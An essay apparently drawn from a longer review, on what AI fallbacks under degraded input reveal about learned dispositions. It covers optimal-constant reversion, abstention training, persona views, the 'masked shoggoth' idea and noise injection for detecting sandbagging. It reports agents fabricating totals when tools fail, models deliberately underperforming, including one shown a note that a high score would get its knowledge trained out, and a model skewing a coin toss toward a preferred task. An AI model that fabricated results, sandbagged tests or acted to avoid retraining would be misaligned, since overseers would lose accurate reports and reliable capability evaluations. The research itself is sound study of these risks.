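# Default behaviour under degraded input as evidence about what a model has learned to do

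## What counts as degraded input, a fallback and a disposition

An AI model produces some output for almost any input, even when the input does not settle what a good output would be. A speech recogniser can return a sentence for a recording of silence, and a language model will continue a garbled conversation. A model's *fallback* is what it produces by default in such a case. Input is *degraded* when it is missing, corrupted, unlike the training data, or drawn from an environment that does not work as the model's instructions describe. Researchers disagree about whether fallbacks reveal tendencies that are missed by ordinary evaluations, which use clear questions and working tools.

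Suppose a shop uses an AI agent (a language model that can call software tools and act on the results) to add up its refunds for March. The database holds 400 refunds, but a fault cuts the reply off after 200, with no error message. The agent reports the sum of those 200 as the month's total, which is about half the true figure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) records a real case much like this one, in which an agent reported revenue of 32,000 when the right answer was 48,750.

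One reader of the shop's log will conclude that the agent tends to assert things it does not know. Another will point out that the arithmetic was correct and that a bookkeeper with the same printout might have written the same number. Kaynar and colleagues count a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact as a *fabrication*, and a report that the data is unavailable (or no result at all) as an *honest failure*. By these definitions, the agent's answer was a fabrication. Both readers can accept that score, because it records only how the run ended.

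### Four kinds of degradation, and noise inside the model

Input can degrade in four ways. The signal may be absent, as with silence or an empty prompt. It may be corrupted, as when static covers speech or a document's words are scrambled. The format may be unfamiliar, with the content intact but arranged in a way that was rare in the model's training. Or the environment may be broken, as when a tool fails, a file is missing from its stated location, or a database returns half its rows, even though every message is well formed.

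These kinds of degraded input overlap, so it would be a mistake to rely on the boundaries between them. The most useful difference is what a model could have noticed. A model can see that a prompt is empty, but if it receives 200 tidy rows from a file that should have had 400, nothing in those rows shows that the rest are missing.

A related method, *noise injection* (also called fuzzing), degrades the computation instead of the input. Researchers add random numbers to a model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) or activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input) and observe what changes. As with degraded input, the aim is to see what the model does when its normal operation is disturbed. The evidence is less direct, however, because noise in the weights changes the model being tested, so a strange output may result from the damage and not reflect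 how the intact model behaves.

### Base models, post-training and the chat template

Whether a format is unfamiliar to a language model depends on how developers trained it. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. They then turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, using dialogues in which they reward the replies they prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result in terms of *personas*, the characters that a language model can simulate. On this account, post-training selects and refines one persona, *the Assistant*, which is the character users normally meet.

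Only the *chat template*, a fixed markup that separates the user's text from the model's own, indicates whose turn it is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every stage of post-training relies on this formatting. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like base models, just continue a sequence of text, and that without the markup that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting. Instead of a poem, the model produced a closing quotation mark and the technical metadata of a programming notebook, as if the request had been a line in such a file.

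Engineers call input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data the model was trained on. The cat poem shows that this depends on which stage's training data we compare it with. A bare sentence is ordinary in the first stage of training and out-of-distribution only for post-training, when the model learned to behave as the Assistant.

A model without its template can behave differently from both its base model and the same model with the template. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small open models questions about themselves, with and without their templates. With the template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer of the "I'm just an AI" sort, and 1% used the language of felt experience. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%, compared with 12% and 5.5% for the corresponding base models. Removing the template therefore brought disclaimers to a rate between the other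 two, but made talk of experience more common than in either. The activations without the template lay, on average, 38% of the way from those of the base model to those of the model with its template.

### Dispositions, capabilities and the usual way to measure them

A *disposition* is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. AI evaluation researchers often use the word *propensity* to mean much the same thing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's propensity, which is what it tends to do, from its capability, which is what it can do. The shop's agent may be able to count the rows it receives and compare the count with the size of the table, but that doesn't establish that it tends to do so.

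There is a formal version of the contrast. In the standard model of a capability, the probability of success on a task rises with ability and never falls again:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot describe a propensity, because too much and too little can both do harm. They multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

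P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. A and an adjustment to a scale the curve so that the probability of success is 1 in the middle of the range and about 0.5 at its edges. If b₂ goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. The two-sided curve suits a readiness to answer on limited information, because an agent can have too much of it and invent totals, or too little and refuse to add up a complete table in case a row is missing.

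Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also complain that many existing tests confuse ability with disposition, since a model that fails an item because it lacks the ability can look biased. They propose using items easy enough that ability is not the limit. The same confusion is hard to avoid with degraded input. If the shop's agent could not have detected the missing rows, its false total is partly a failure of ability.

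Google's situational judgement tests illustrate how researchers ordinarily measure dispositions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) began with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion". They kept the 155 that could be rewritten as tendencies in giving advice and generated 16 short scenarios from each. Each scenario offers two possible actions, one that expresses the trait and one that opposes it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not yet checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged the case preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

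Three people checked each scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 out of 2,480 that all three found coherent and faithful to the original statement. They then sampled 20 free-text answers per scenario from each of 25 models, and another model matched every answer to one of the two actions. They measured the disposition as the share of answers that chose the trait's action. The models' ratings of themselves were much less informative. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people were divided.

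Taubenfeld and colleagues screen their scenarios carefully, and this keeps degraded input out. They give a scenario to a model only if the raters agree that it is coherent. They also instruct the model to commit to one action, and they leave how a model should express uncertainty to other research. Their test would therefore miss a tendency that appears only when the input is broken.

Ordinary evaluation gives degraded input some attention. The battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to express a view without the necessary information. Earlier work by the same group found that this propensity helped to predict success on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. In those benchmarks, however, the missing information is a deliberate part of a well-formed question, which is seldom true of real faults.

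### Masks and mimics

Philosophers have argued for decades about how a disposition relates to the behaviour that displays it. The simplest theory is that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions. A glass is fragile, for example, if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples, and two of them bear directly on fallbacks.

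A fragile glass packed in foam does not break when struck, although it seems as fragile as ever. The foam is a *mask* because it blocks the process by which the blow would break the glass, without changing the glass itself. The opposite case is a *mimic*. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish is broken after a blow, as a fragile dish would be, but for a reason that has little to do with fragility.

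A fallback may reveal a tendency the agent already had, or the fault itself may have produced the behaviour. If an agent makes up figures when it receives a half-empty table, it could have a tendency to do so that post-training or a strict instruction normally holds in check, and the fault may have removed that check. Or it could have no such tendency, and the half-empty table may have caused it to make up figures in this case. It is also possible that nothing was holding the tendency in check and it had never been tested, since an evaluation in which every tool works may never give the agent an occasion to make up figures.

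One way to tell a mask from a mimic is to look at the process that produced the result. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, observes that fragile things usually break by a certain direct and standard process, which the styrofoam dish does not undergo. Similarly, an agent that saw rows were missing and made up the rest reached the shop's false total by a different process from one that added what it had and never suspected a gap. Lewis adds that some dispositional concepts do not depend on the process. HIV kills by disabling the body's defences and leaving other infections to do the rest, but it is still called a lethal virus. The shop's owner can likewise ignore the process, because he only needs to know whether to trust the total. Someone who wants to know whether the same agent would invent a figure elsewhere needs the stricter concept, which takes the process into account.

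Lewis also holds that dispositions are intrinsic to a thing, so two exact duplicates have the same dispositions wherever they are. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to cross because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie is his brother's. If nearly any agent would report a false total from that database, the false total may likewise seem to have its source in the database.

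A disposition is *finkish*, the term in the paper's title, if testing for it would make it vanish. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish, as when a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live the moment anything touches it. Degraded input might similarly give the Assistant a tendency it did not have a moment earlier, and the test would then accurately detect a tendency that the test itself had created.

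According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen dispute these examples. They reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but to break when struck *without the packing*. Lewis suspects that the dispute over masks may be a difference in book-keeping. For AI models, the conditions are worth stating anyway, because nobody can check the claim that a model "is a fabricator" until they are specified, as in "fabricates when a tool returns truncated data without warning". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, argues that it is risky to infer a model's beliefs and goals from one test, because a model has no single character and will play many roles on request.

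### How much one fallback proves

The *likelihood ratio* is the appropriate standard for judging whether a fallback is evidence of a disposition. It is how often the fallback occurs in models that have the disposition, divided by how often it occurs in models that lack it. A frequent and alarming fallback is still weak evidence if this ratio is close to one.

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before seeing any faulted run, that there is a 20% chance that a certain model tends to invent data. Suppose also that models with this tendency fabricate in 40% of faulted runs and models without it in 30%, because the fault can mislead either kind. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the tendency, and 80 of those would fabricate in a given faulted run. Of the other 800, 240 would fabricate. So 80 of the 320 models that fabricate have the tendency, and seeing the model fabricate once raises the evaluator's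 estimate only from 20% to 25%, which hardly justifies running the experiment.

If models without the tendency fabricated in only 5% of runs, the 240 would shrink to 40, the 80 would stay the same, and the probability would rise from 20% to about 67%. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, but the likelihood ratio is now 8 instead of 1.33. At a ratio of 1.33, it would take seven or eight fabrications to shift the probability as far as one does at a ratio of 8, and only if the runs were independent, which repeated runs of one task under one fault are not. A run without a fabrication is also evidence, though weaker. With the 5% rate, one such run lowers the probability from 20% to about 14%.

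The rate of the fallback among models that lack the tendency is hard to measure, because nobody has a set of models known to lack it. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether the training data alone would predict the fallback, whether other models do the same under the same fault, and whether a model that invents things under a fault also invents them when its input is intact.

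### Four views of the fallback

The most deflationary view is that a fallback is an average of the training data, the output that would have given the lowest training loss if the model had been unable to see its input. A second view holds that degraded input exposes what training covered over, which could be the base model or, in what Marks and colleagues call the masked shoggoth, an alien agent that merely plays the Assistant. The persona view holds that strange input changes which character the model plays, so the fallback is the behaviour of a character other than the usual Assistant. A fourth view holds that the fault itself produces the behaviour, and that what a broken tool returns matters more than which model receives it.

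## First view: the fallback is an average of the training data

An image classifier has to output a probability for every class, even when the photograph is too noisy for anyone to make out. On the first view, its output for such a photograph is roughly what it would have been with no photograph at all. The input carries too little signal to matter, so the network falls back on what it learned regardless of input, which is a kind of average of the training data. If this view is right, anyone who knows the training data and the rule for scoring errors can predict the fallback.

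*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) sets out the view in its most general form. Kang and colleagues found that a network's predictions on out-of-distribution input often drift towards one fixed value, which they call the *optimal constant solution*. Many researchers had assumed that networks behave erratically on such input and make predictions that are both wrong and confident.

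### The best answer without looking

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The optimal constant solution is the output f that gives the lowest average loss over the N training examples if the network must give the same output for all of them:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and L is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

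Classifiers usually train with the *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Suppose 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs. A network that always answers "90% cat" has an average loss of about 0.76, and one that always answers "50% cat" has a loss of 0.69. Always answering "70% cat" gives a loss of 0.61, the lowest of any constant answer. The optimal constant solution for cross-entropy is therefore the set of label frequencies. For squared error, it is the average label. For a Gaussian loss, which trains a network to predict a value and a margin of error, the optimal constant solution is the average label with a wide margin.

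Kang and colleagues trained networks with these three losses on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, then tested the networks on shifted data, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, and skin lesions from patients in other countries. They scored how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small separate classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate the two, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. They measured the distance between the predictions and the optimal constant with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, or with squared distance for the squared-error networks. Across the many plotted points, the predictions tended to move closer to the constant as the unfamiliarity score rose, under all three losses.

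The networks that output a margin of error gave wider margins as the input became stranger. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar input just makes all of a network's outputs smaller. Smaller outputs would even out a classifier's probabilities, but they would not widen the margins of error.

The evidence from text is weaker. The researchers kept only the new Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to have lower confidence on inputs they misclassify, so this selection may explain some of the movement towards the constant.

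### Why the constant takes over

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds *biases*, numbers that are the same for every input. If the product shrinks, the biases determine more of the output.

Kang and colleagues checked this in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the product of weights and signal shrank progressively through the later layers. This seems to happen because a trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few patterns. Those patterns make up most of the signal from a training image but less of the signal from an unfamiliar one, so less of it gets through. The researchers also computed what the network would output if the input contributed nothing at a late layer, leaving only the biases. That output closely matched the optimal constant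 solution.

They also proved some results for much simpler networks. These networks have two classes, no biases, and *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. They are trained with an idealised form of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps. If such a network is deep and wide enough, training drives it towards weights that respond almost exclusively to one pattern in each layer. An input whose signal lacks that pattern at any layer then produces a very small output. The theorem does not establish that unfamiliar inputs lack the pattern. That remains a hypothesis, which the experiments support.

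The researchers added a single bias to the final layer and proved that it depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

### Where it fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first involves *adversarial* inputs, which were digits they had altered to fool the classifier. These were more unfamiliar than the originals, yet the classifier's predictions moved away from the constant. The internal signals grew instead of shrinking, perhaps because a search for misleading inputs finds ones that fit the weights unusually well.

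The other exception is a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but speckling them with *impulse noise* made it predict higher and higher ages. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, noise that a human viewer would see as a loss of information gave the network false information. An evaluator who adds noise to an input therefore cannot assume that the model has nothing left to base its answer on.

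Networks fail differently when inputs are extremely large. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that a ReLU network's output becomes linear far enough from its training data in any direction. Its predictions can then grow without limit, and a classifier can become arbitrarily confident. Rocha and colleagues observed the same divergence with a smoother type of unit.

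The two sets of results are compatible. In a ReLU network without biases, an input 100 times as large gives an output 100 times as large, so the output cannot revert to a constant for inputs of every size. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by limiting the size of the inputs, and pixel values are limited too. The claim of reversion therefore applies to unfamiliar patterns of ordinary magnitude. Language models rescale their internal signals, so runaway growth is less of a concern for them.

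### Choosing the fallback through the loss

If the fallback is the optimal constant, a developer can choose it by choosing the loss. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with photographs in ten equally common classes. A correct label earns +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

and abstaining is much better. They trained one network to predict the reward of every option, and a simple rule then picked the option with the highest prediction. The optimal constant for this network is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so at the constant it abstains. An ordinary classifier has a different optimal constant, 10% for each class. Abstaining is never the correct label of a photograph, so the classifier goes on guessing however bad the picture is.

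The researchers ran the comparison on four datasets. On familiar images, the two methods earned similar rewards. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often while the classifier almost never did, and the gap in reward widened. The fallback therefore revealed a difference that an ordinary test on clear images would mostly have missed, but it showed only which loss the developers had used, which they already knew.

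### From labels to words

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so tokens take the place of labels. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) notes that, without any context, a model gets the lowest loss by giving each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Punctuation marks and articles are the most frequent tokens in English. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model's output moves closer to these frequencies as its confidence falls.

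Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found where models from four families store the frequencies. A single direction in the final layer encodes them, and this allowed the researchers to split every prediction into two factors:

p(w | context) ∝ p_freq(w)^λ × L(w)

Here p_freq(w) is the frequency of token w, L(w) is the context's contribution, and λ is the weight the model gives to frequency. Frequency has its full effect at λ = 1 and no effect at λ = 0. A negative λ makes common tokens less likely.

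On 200 passages from Wikipedia, λ started high and fell as the text went on. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high throughout. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. It therefore seems to track how much the model can get from its context rather than the context's length.

Larger models had lower values of λ, as did 12 of 13 models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics, and in Llama 3.1 70B it fell below zero. These comparisons come from late positions in clean text, and the shuffling test used a model with only about a billion parameters, so it is still unknown how far a large model reverts to the average when its context is scrambled.

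The bias towards frequent tokens also affects responses to clean input. In a problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, Llama 3.2 3B left the host out of the count. After "There are 4 friends" it wrote a comma, where the word "invited" would have led it to include him. Reducing λ to 65% of its usual value made "invited" the most likely next word. Across 1,536 such problems, this reduction removed about 14% of the model's errors. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two improved by a statistically significant amount.

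### The blind guess of a fine-tuned model

Token frequencies cannot be the whole fallback of a language model, because sampling from them would give a jumble of commas and articles. When a chatbot invents a biography, or the speech recogniser Whisper returns a sentence for silence, the grammar is usually intact. An input normally settles some things, such as the language and the kind of answer, so the view needs to be amended to an average over only what the input leaves open.

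Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a version of this idea. They looked at *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrower set of examples. Some of those examples ask about things the base model never learned. It cannot work out the right answer to each of them, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like. The researchers call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

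P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum is over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. This is again the optimal constant solution, but for this subset of the data.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities approached an even spread. In a second version, they kept the familiar training examples unchanged but made the answers to the unfamiliar ones half B and half C. The model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions then approached that split.

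On trivia questions, a model fine-tuned on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, fine-tuned after researchers had relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", answered "I don't know" instead. As a control, they gave a third model the same number of "I don't know" labels without tying them to unfamiliar questions. It answered "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the second model's behaviour depended on which examples had the label rather than how many did.

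The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of target answers. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four options had an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it abstained.

Kang and colleagues then applied this to longer texts, where another model supplies the rewards and can be wrong about unfamiliar facts. They trained that reward model so that it defaulted to a low score on unfamiliar facts. For film and book plots, 45% of statements were true after ordinary fine-tuning, 54% with a standard reward model, and 80% with theirs. Asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with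 their reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

This suggests a simple explanation for the shop agent's false total. If every example in its fine-tuning ended with a confident figure, even when the model could not have known it, then a confident figure is its blind guess. The argument has a gap, however, because the test questions in these experiments had the same form as the fine-tuning data and only their content was unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues expected nonsense when the form is unfamiliar too, and left that case aside. Their account also does not cover partly familiar questions, which they note make up most real ones.

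### When rewards miss the intended default

Several later groups have tried to set the fallback through rewards. They start from the observation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that most training and evaluation gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, so models score better by guessing. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention soon fell almost to zero when it scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, but the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate when abstention scored 0. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a changed reward led Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, to do so on 55% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge. Most of the questions it abstained on were ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

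Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that without a penalty for needless abstention, a model refuses many questions it could answer. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which early training pushes a model into refusing and leaves it too few answers to learn from.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −λ (here λ is a penalty, not the weight on frequency above) and abstaining 0, a rational agent answers when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). For a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%. They trained Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. Training on the hard questions reduced a tendency to answer that also applied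 to the easy ones. Within ten training steps, the smaller model's median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

Refusing was the best single response to use for every question in that mixture. The model had adopted refusal, its default for unreadable questions, even for questions it could read perfectly well. An evaluator who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the model was cautious or, wrongly, that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

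A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered after more than 6,000 steps. As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use it. Similarly, the reward predictor for photographs learned the value of each option, and a separate rule made the choice.

### When the fallback is more specific than an average

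The clearest evidence against simple reversion to the average comes from an experiment in which the average is known exactly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on made-up biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. Early in training, the models predicted only how common each university or employer was in the whole population, which is the best single prediction to use for everyone. Once they had learned facts about individuals, they did not return to this average when given a name that was not in the training data. They put too much confidence in particular wrong answers, and their loss was worse than the average would have given, though they were less confident than they were about people they had learned about.

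A difference in training data may explain why this seems to conflict with the multiple-choice results. Llama 2's fine-tuning set contained many questions it could not answer, so it could learn to make a blind guess. The biographies repeated the same people until the model had learned them. By the end of training, few names were unfamiliar, and little penalised a confident answer about an unfamiliar person. If this explanation is right, reversion to the average depends on whether training included cases where the average was the best available answer.

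Familiar associations can also override information in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers wrote 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, and the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a second test, models had to choose between two similar scientists when a single fact ruled one out. The models often chose wrongly, even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

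Hu and colleagues' rates show that the default differs from one prompt to another. "Walk" is the usual answer to questions about short distances and is unrelated to the average answer to all questions. The rates do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the questions were built around a tempting wrong answer.

### An average is also a tendency

Someone who holds the first view should concede that reverting to an average is itself something a model has learned to do, and that this learned tendency counts as a disposition. The reward predictor reliably abstains when its images are noisy, and this tendency is intrinsic in Lewis's sense because it results from the predictor's own weights.

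The tendency need not involve goals or values. The reward predictor and the ordinary classifier behave differently because they learned different constants from their loss functions. We could fairly describe the first one's behaviour as cautious and the second's as reckless, but neither network needs to represent risk. Similarly, Llama 2 changed from inventing answers to admitting ignorance when the researchers changed the labels on its unfamiliar examples, so it would be odd to say that the first version wanted to deceive.

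But tracing a tendency to training doesn't show whether it reflects a value, because developers also use examples and rewards to train in whatever values a model has. A better test is whether the fallback changes with what is at stake. Suppose the shop's agent invents high totals when the manager's bonus depends on sales, and low totals when the shop's tax bill depends on them. A single default figure would not explain that pattern.

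A defender of the first view could reply that reports written by people with a bonus at stake contain inflated figures, so the fallback is still an average, only a more specific one. That may be true, but the view rules out less when the average may depend on more of the input. If it may depend on the whole input, every output of a base model counts as an average of its training data. The view makes a prediction only if someone specifies beforehand which parts of the input the model can still use. If such a prediction succeeds, any model with the same training data and loss should show the same fallback, whatever its goals, so the likelihood ratio for a claim about goals is close to one.

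## Second view: degradation exposes what training covered over

On the second view, a fault exposes a tendency that the model had all along. This may be why the shop's agent gave a false total. In its first stage of training, it read many ledgers and reports in which a figure nearly always follows the word "Total". Post-training then taught it to check its data and admit gaps. If post-training only covered the earlier habit of supplying a figure, without removing it, a fault unlike anything in post-training may bring the habit back.

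A separate argument applies to models that conceal answers. Such a model has to work out the answer, detect that the situation calls for concealment, and produce a believable substitute, while a candid model only has to do the first step. Random damage should therefore disrupt concealment before it disrupts candid answering, much as a drunk person may let slip a secret while still talking sensibly.

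### How thin the surface is

Some of the best evidence for a thin surface comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks in reasoning and knowledge, and measured how this changed each layer's internal state h for an input x. They split the change into two parts:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

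F̄ is the average change, which is the same for every input, and F̃(x) is the part that varies with the input. The average accounted for 83% of the change, measured by squared length. Models with only the constant part of the fine-tuning update retained 85% of their improvement.

They then trained an adapter that can only add one fixed vector at each layer. Mean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters, reached 74.5%. A fixed vector contains no information about the particular question, so the base model must already have had most of the ability the tasks required. The constant part produced a smaller share of the gain (74%) when the task was an arbitrary cipher or lookup table that the base model could not have known.

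Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training adds anything fundamentally new. Language models have difficulty learning encryption schemes that are rare in their original training data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to learn to solve them from scratch.

Even if training changes a model only superficially, noise may not undo the change. A model's internal state has thousands of dimensions, and a random vector in that space is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so noise is unlikely to cancel the shift that training produced. Gröger and colleagues found that a LoRA update with random weights had a cosine similarity of 0.06 with the learned shift, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Noise strong enough to overwhelm the shift would probably overwhelm much of the other information in the state too.

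### The masked shoggoth

The strong form of the second view holds that the underlying language model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Such a model is called a masked shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor who makes Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors, except that the shoggoth need not have a human-like mind. On sufficiently strange input, it might stop playing the Assistant and pursue its own goals.

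Marks and colleagues think strong versions of this picture fit the evidence poorly. When they remove the chat formatting, post-trained models usually continue a document much as base models do, as when the cat poem turned into notebook metadata. The post-trained models also show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do.

There are exceptions. In one test, a user's message offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text from the point where the coin lands. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, it leaned towards the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

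The preferences are the ones the Assistant expresses, so they are poor evidence of alien goals. A defender of the shoggoth view can still argue that they belong to the language model itself, since it was not writing the Assistant's words. But the router and operating-system views, which give the underlying model little or no agency, can explain them too. The result also counts against the view that post-training only affects the surface, because post-training influenced text that the Assistant was not writing.

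The weaker form of the second view doesn't require a hidden agent, since a model can have an old habit of filling in totals without wanting anything. Researchers can test this version by checking whether the base model shows the same tendency at least as strongly under the same fault. Maczan's comparison supports it only partly. Without their chat templates, the models gave disclaimers at a rate closer to that of the base models, but they talked about felt experience more than the base models did, so exposure of the base model cannot fully explain the results.

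### Noise as a test for sandbagging

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It matters because regulators and developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes detecting it by adding random noise to a model's weights. The method assumes that noise will almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, but that in a sandbagging model it will sometimes break whatever holds the score down while leaving enough of the ability intact for the score to rise.

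They studied models that sandbagged for three reasons. Some had a prompt telling them to get questions wrong. Others were *password-locked*, meaning earlier researchers had fine-tuned them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the third case, the prompt asked Mistral Large for its best performance, but the model also saw a developer's note about the test. According to the note, if the model scored above 5% on arithmetic, the developers would not deploy it and would train the knowledge out of it.

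The models ranged from a few billion parameters to more than a hundred billion, and came from the Llama, Mistral, Phi-3 and DeepSeek families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), school science (AI2), hazardous knowledge (WMDP), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). For each combination, the researchers tried five random noise patterns at many strengths and calculated an improvement ratio:

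φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score with noise. The table gives some of the ratios Tice and colleagues obtained.

| Model and benchmark | Cause of sandbagging | φ when not sandbagging | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-small, WMDP | prompt | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
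| Mistral 7B, WMDP | password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version improved more in every combination they tried, and the difference was statistically significant wherever they repeated the measurement. A simple classifier given only the ratios identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy in models it had not been trained on. It was least accurate on Phi-3-small.

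Sandbagging models sometimes improved only slightly more than honest ones. Llama 3 8B improved by 18% on WMDP when sandbagging and by 14% on GSM8K when answering honestly. A single noise pattern was also often not enough to tell the two apart. On GSM8K, one pattern beat the best result from the corresponding honest model only 58% of the time.

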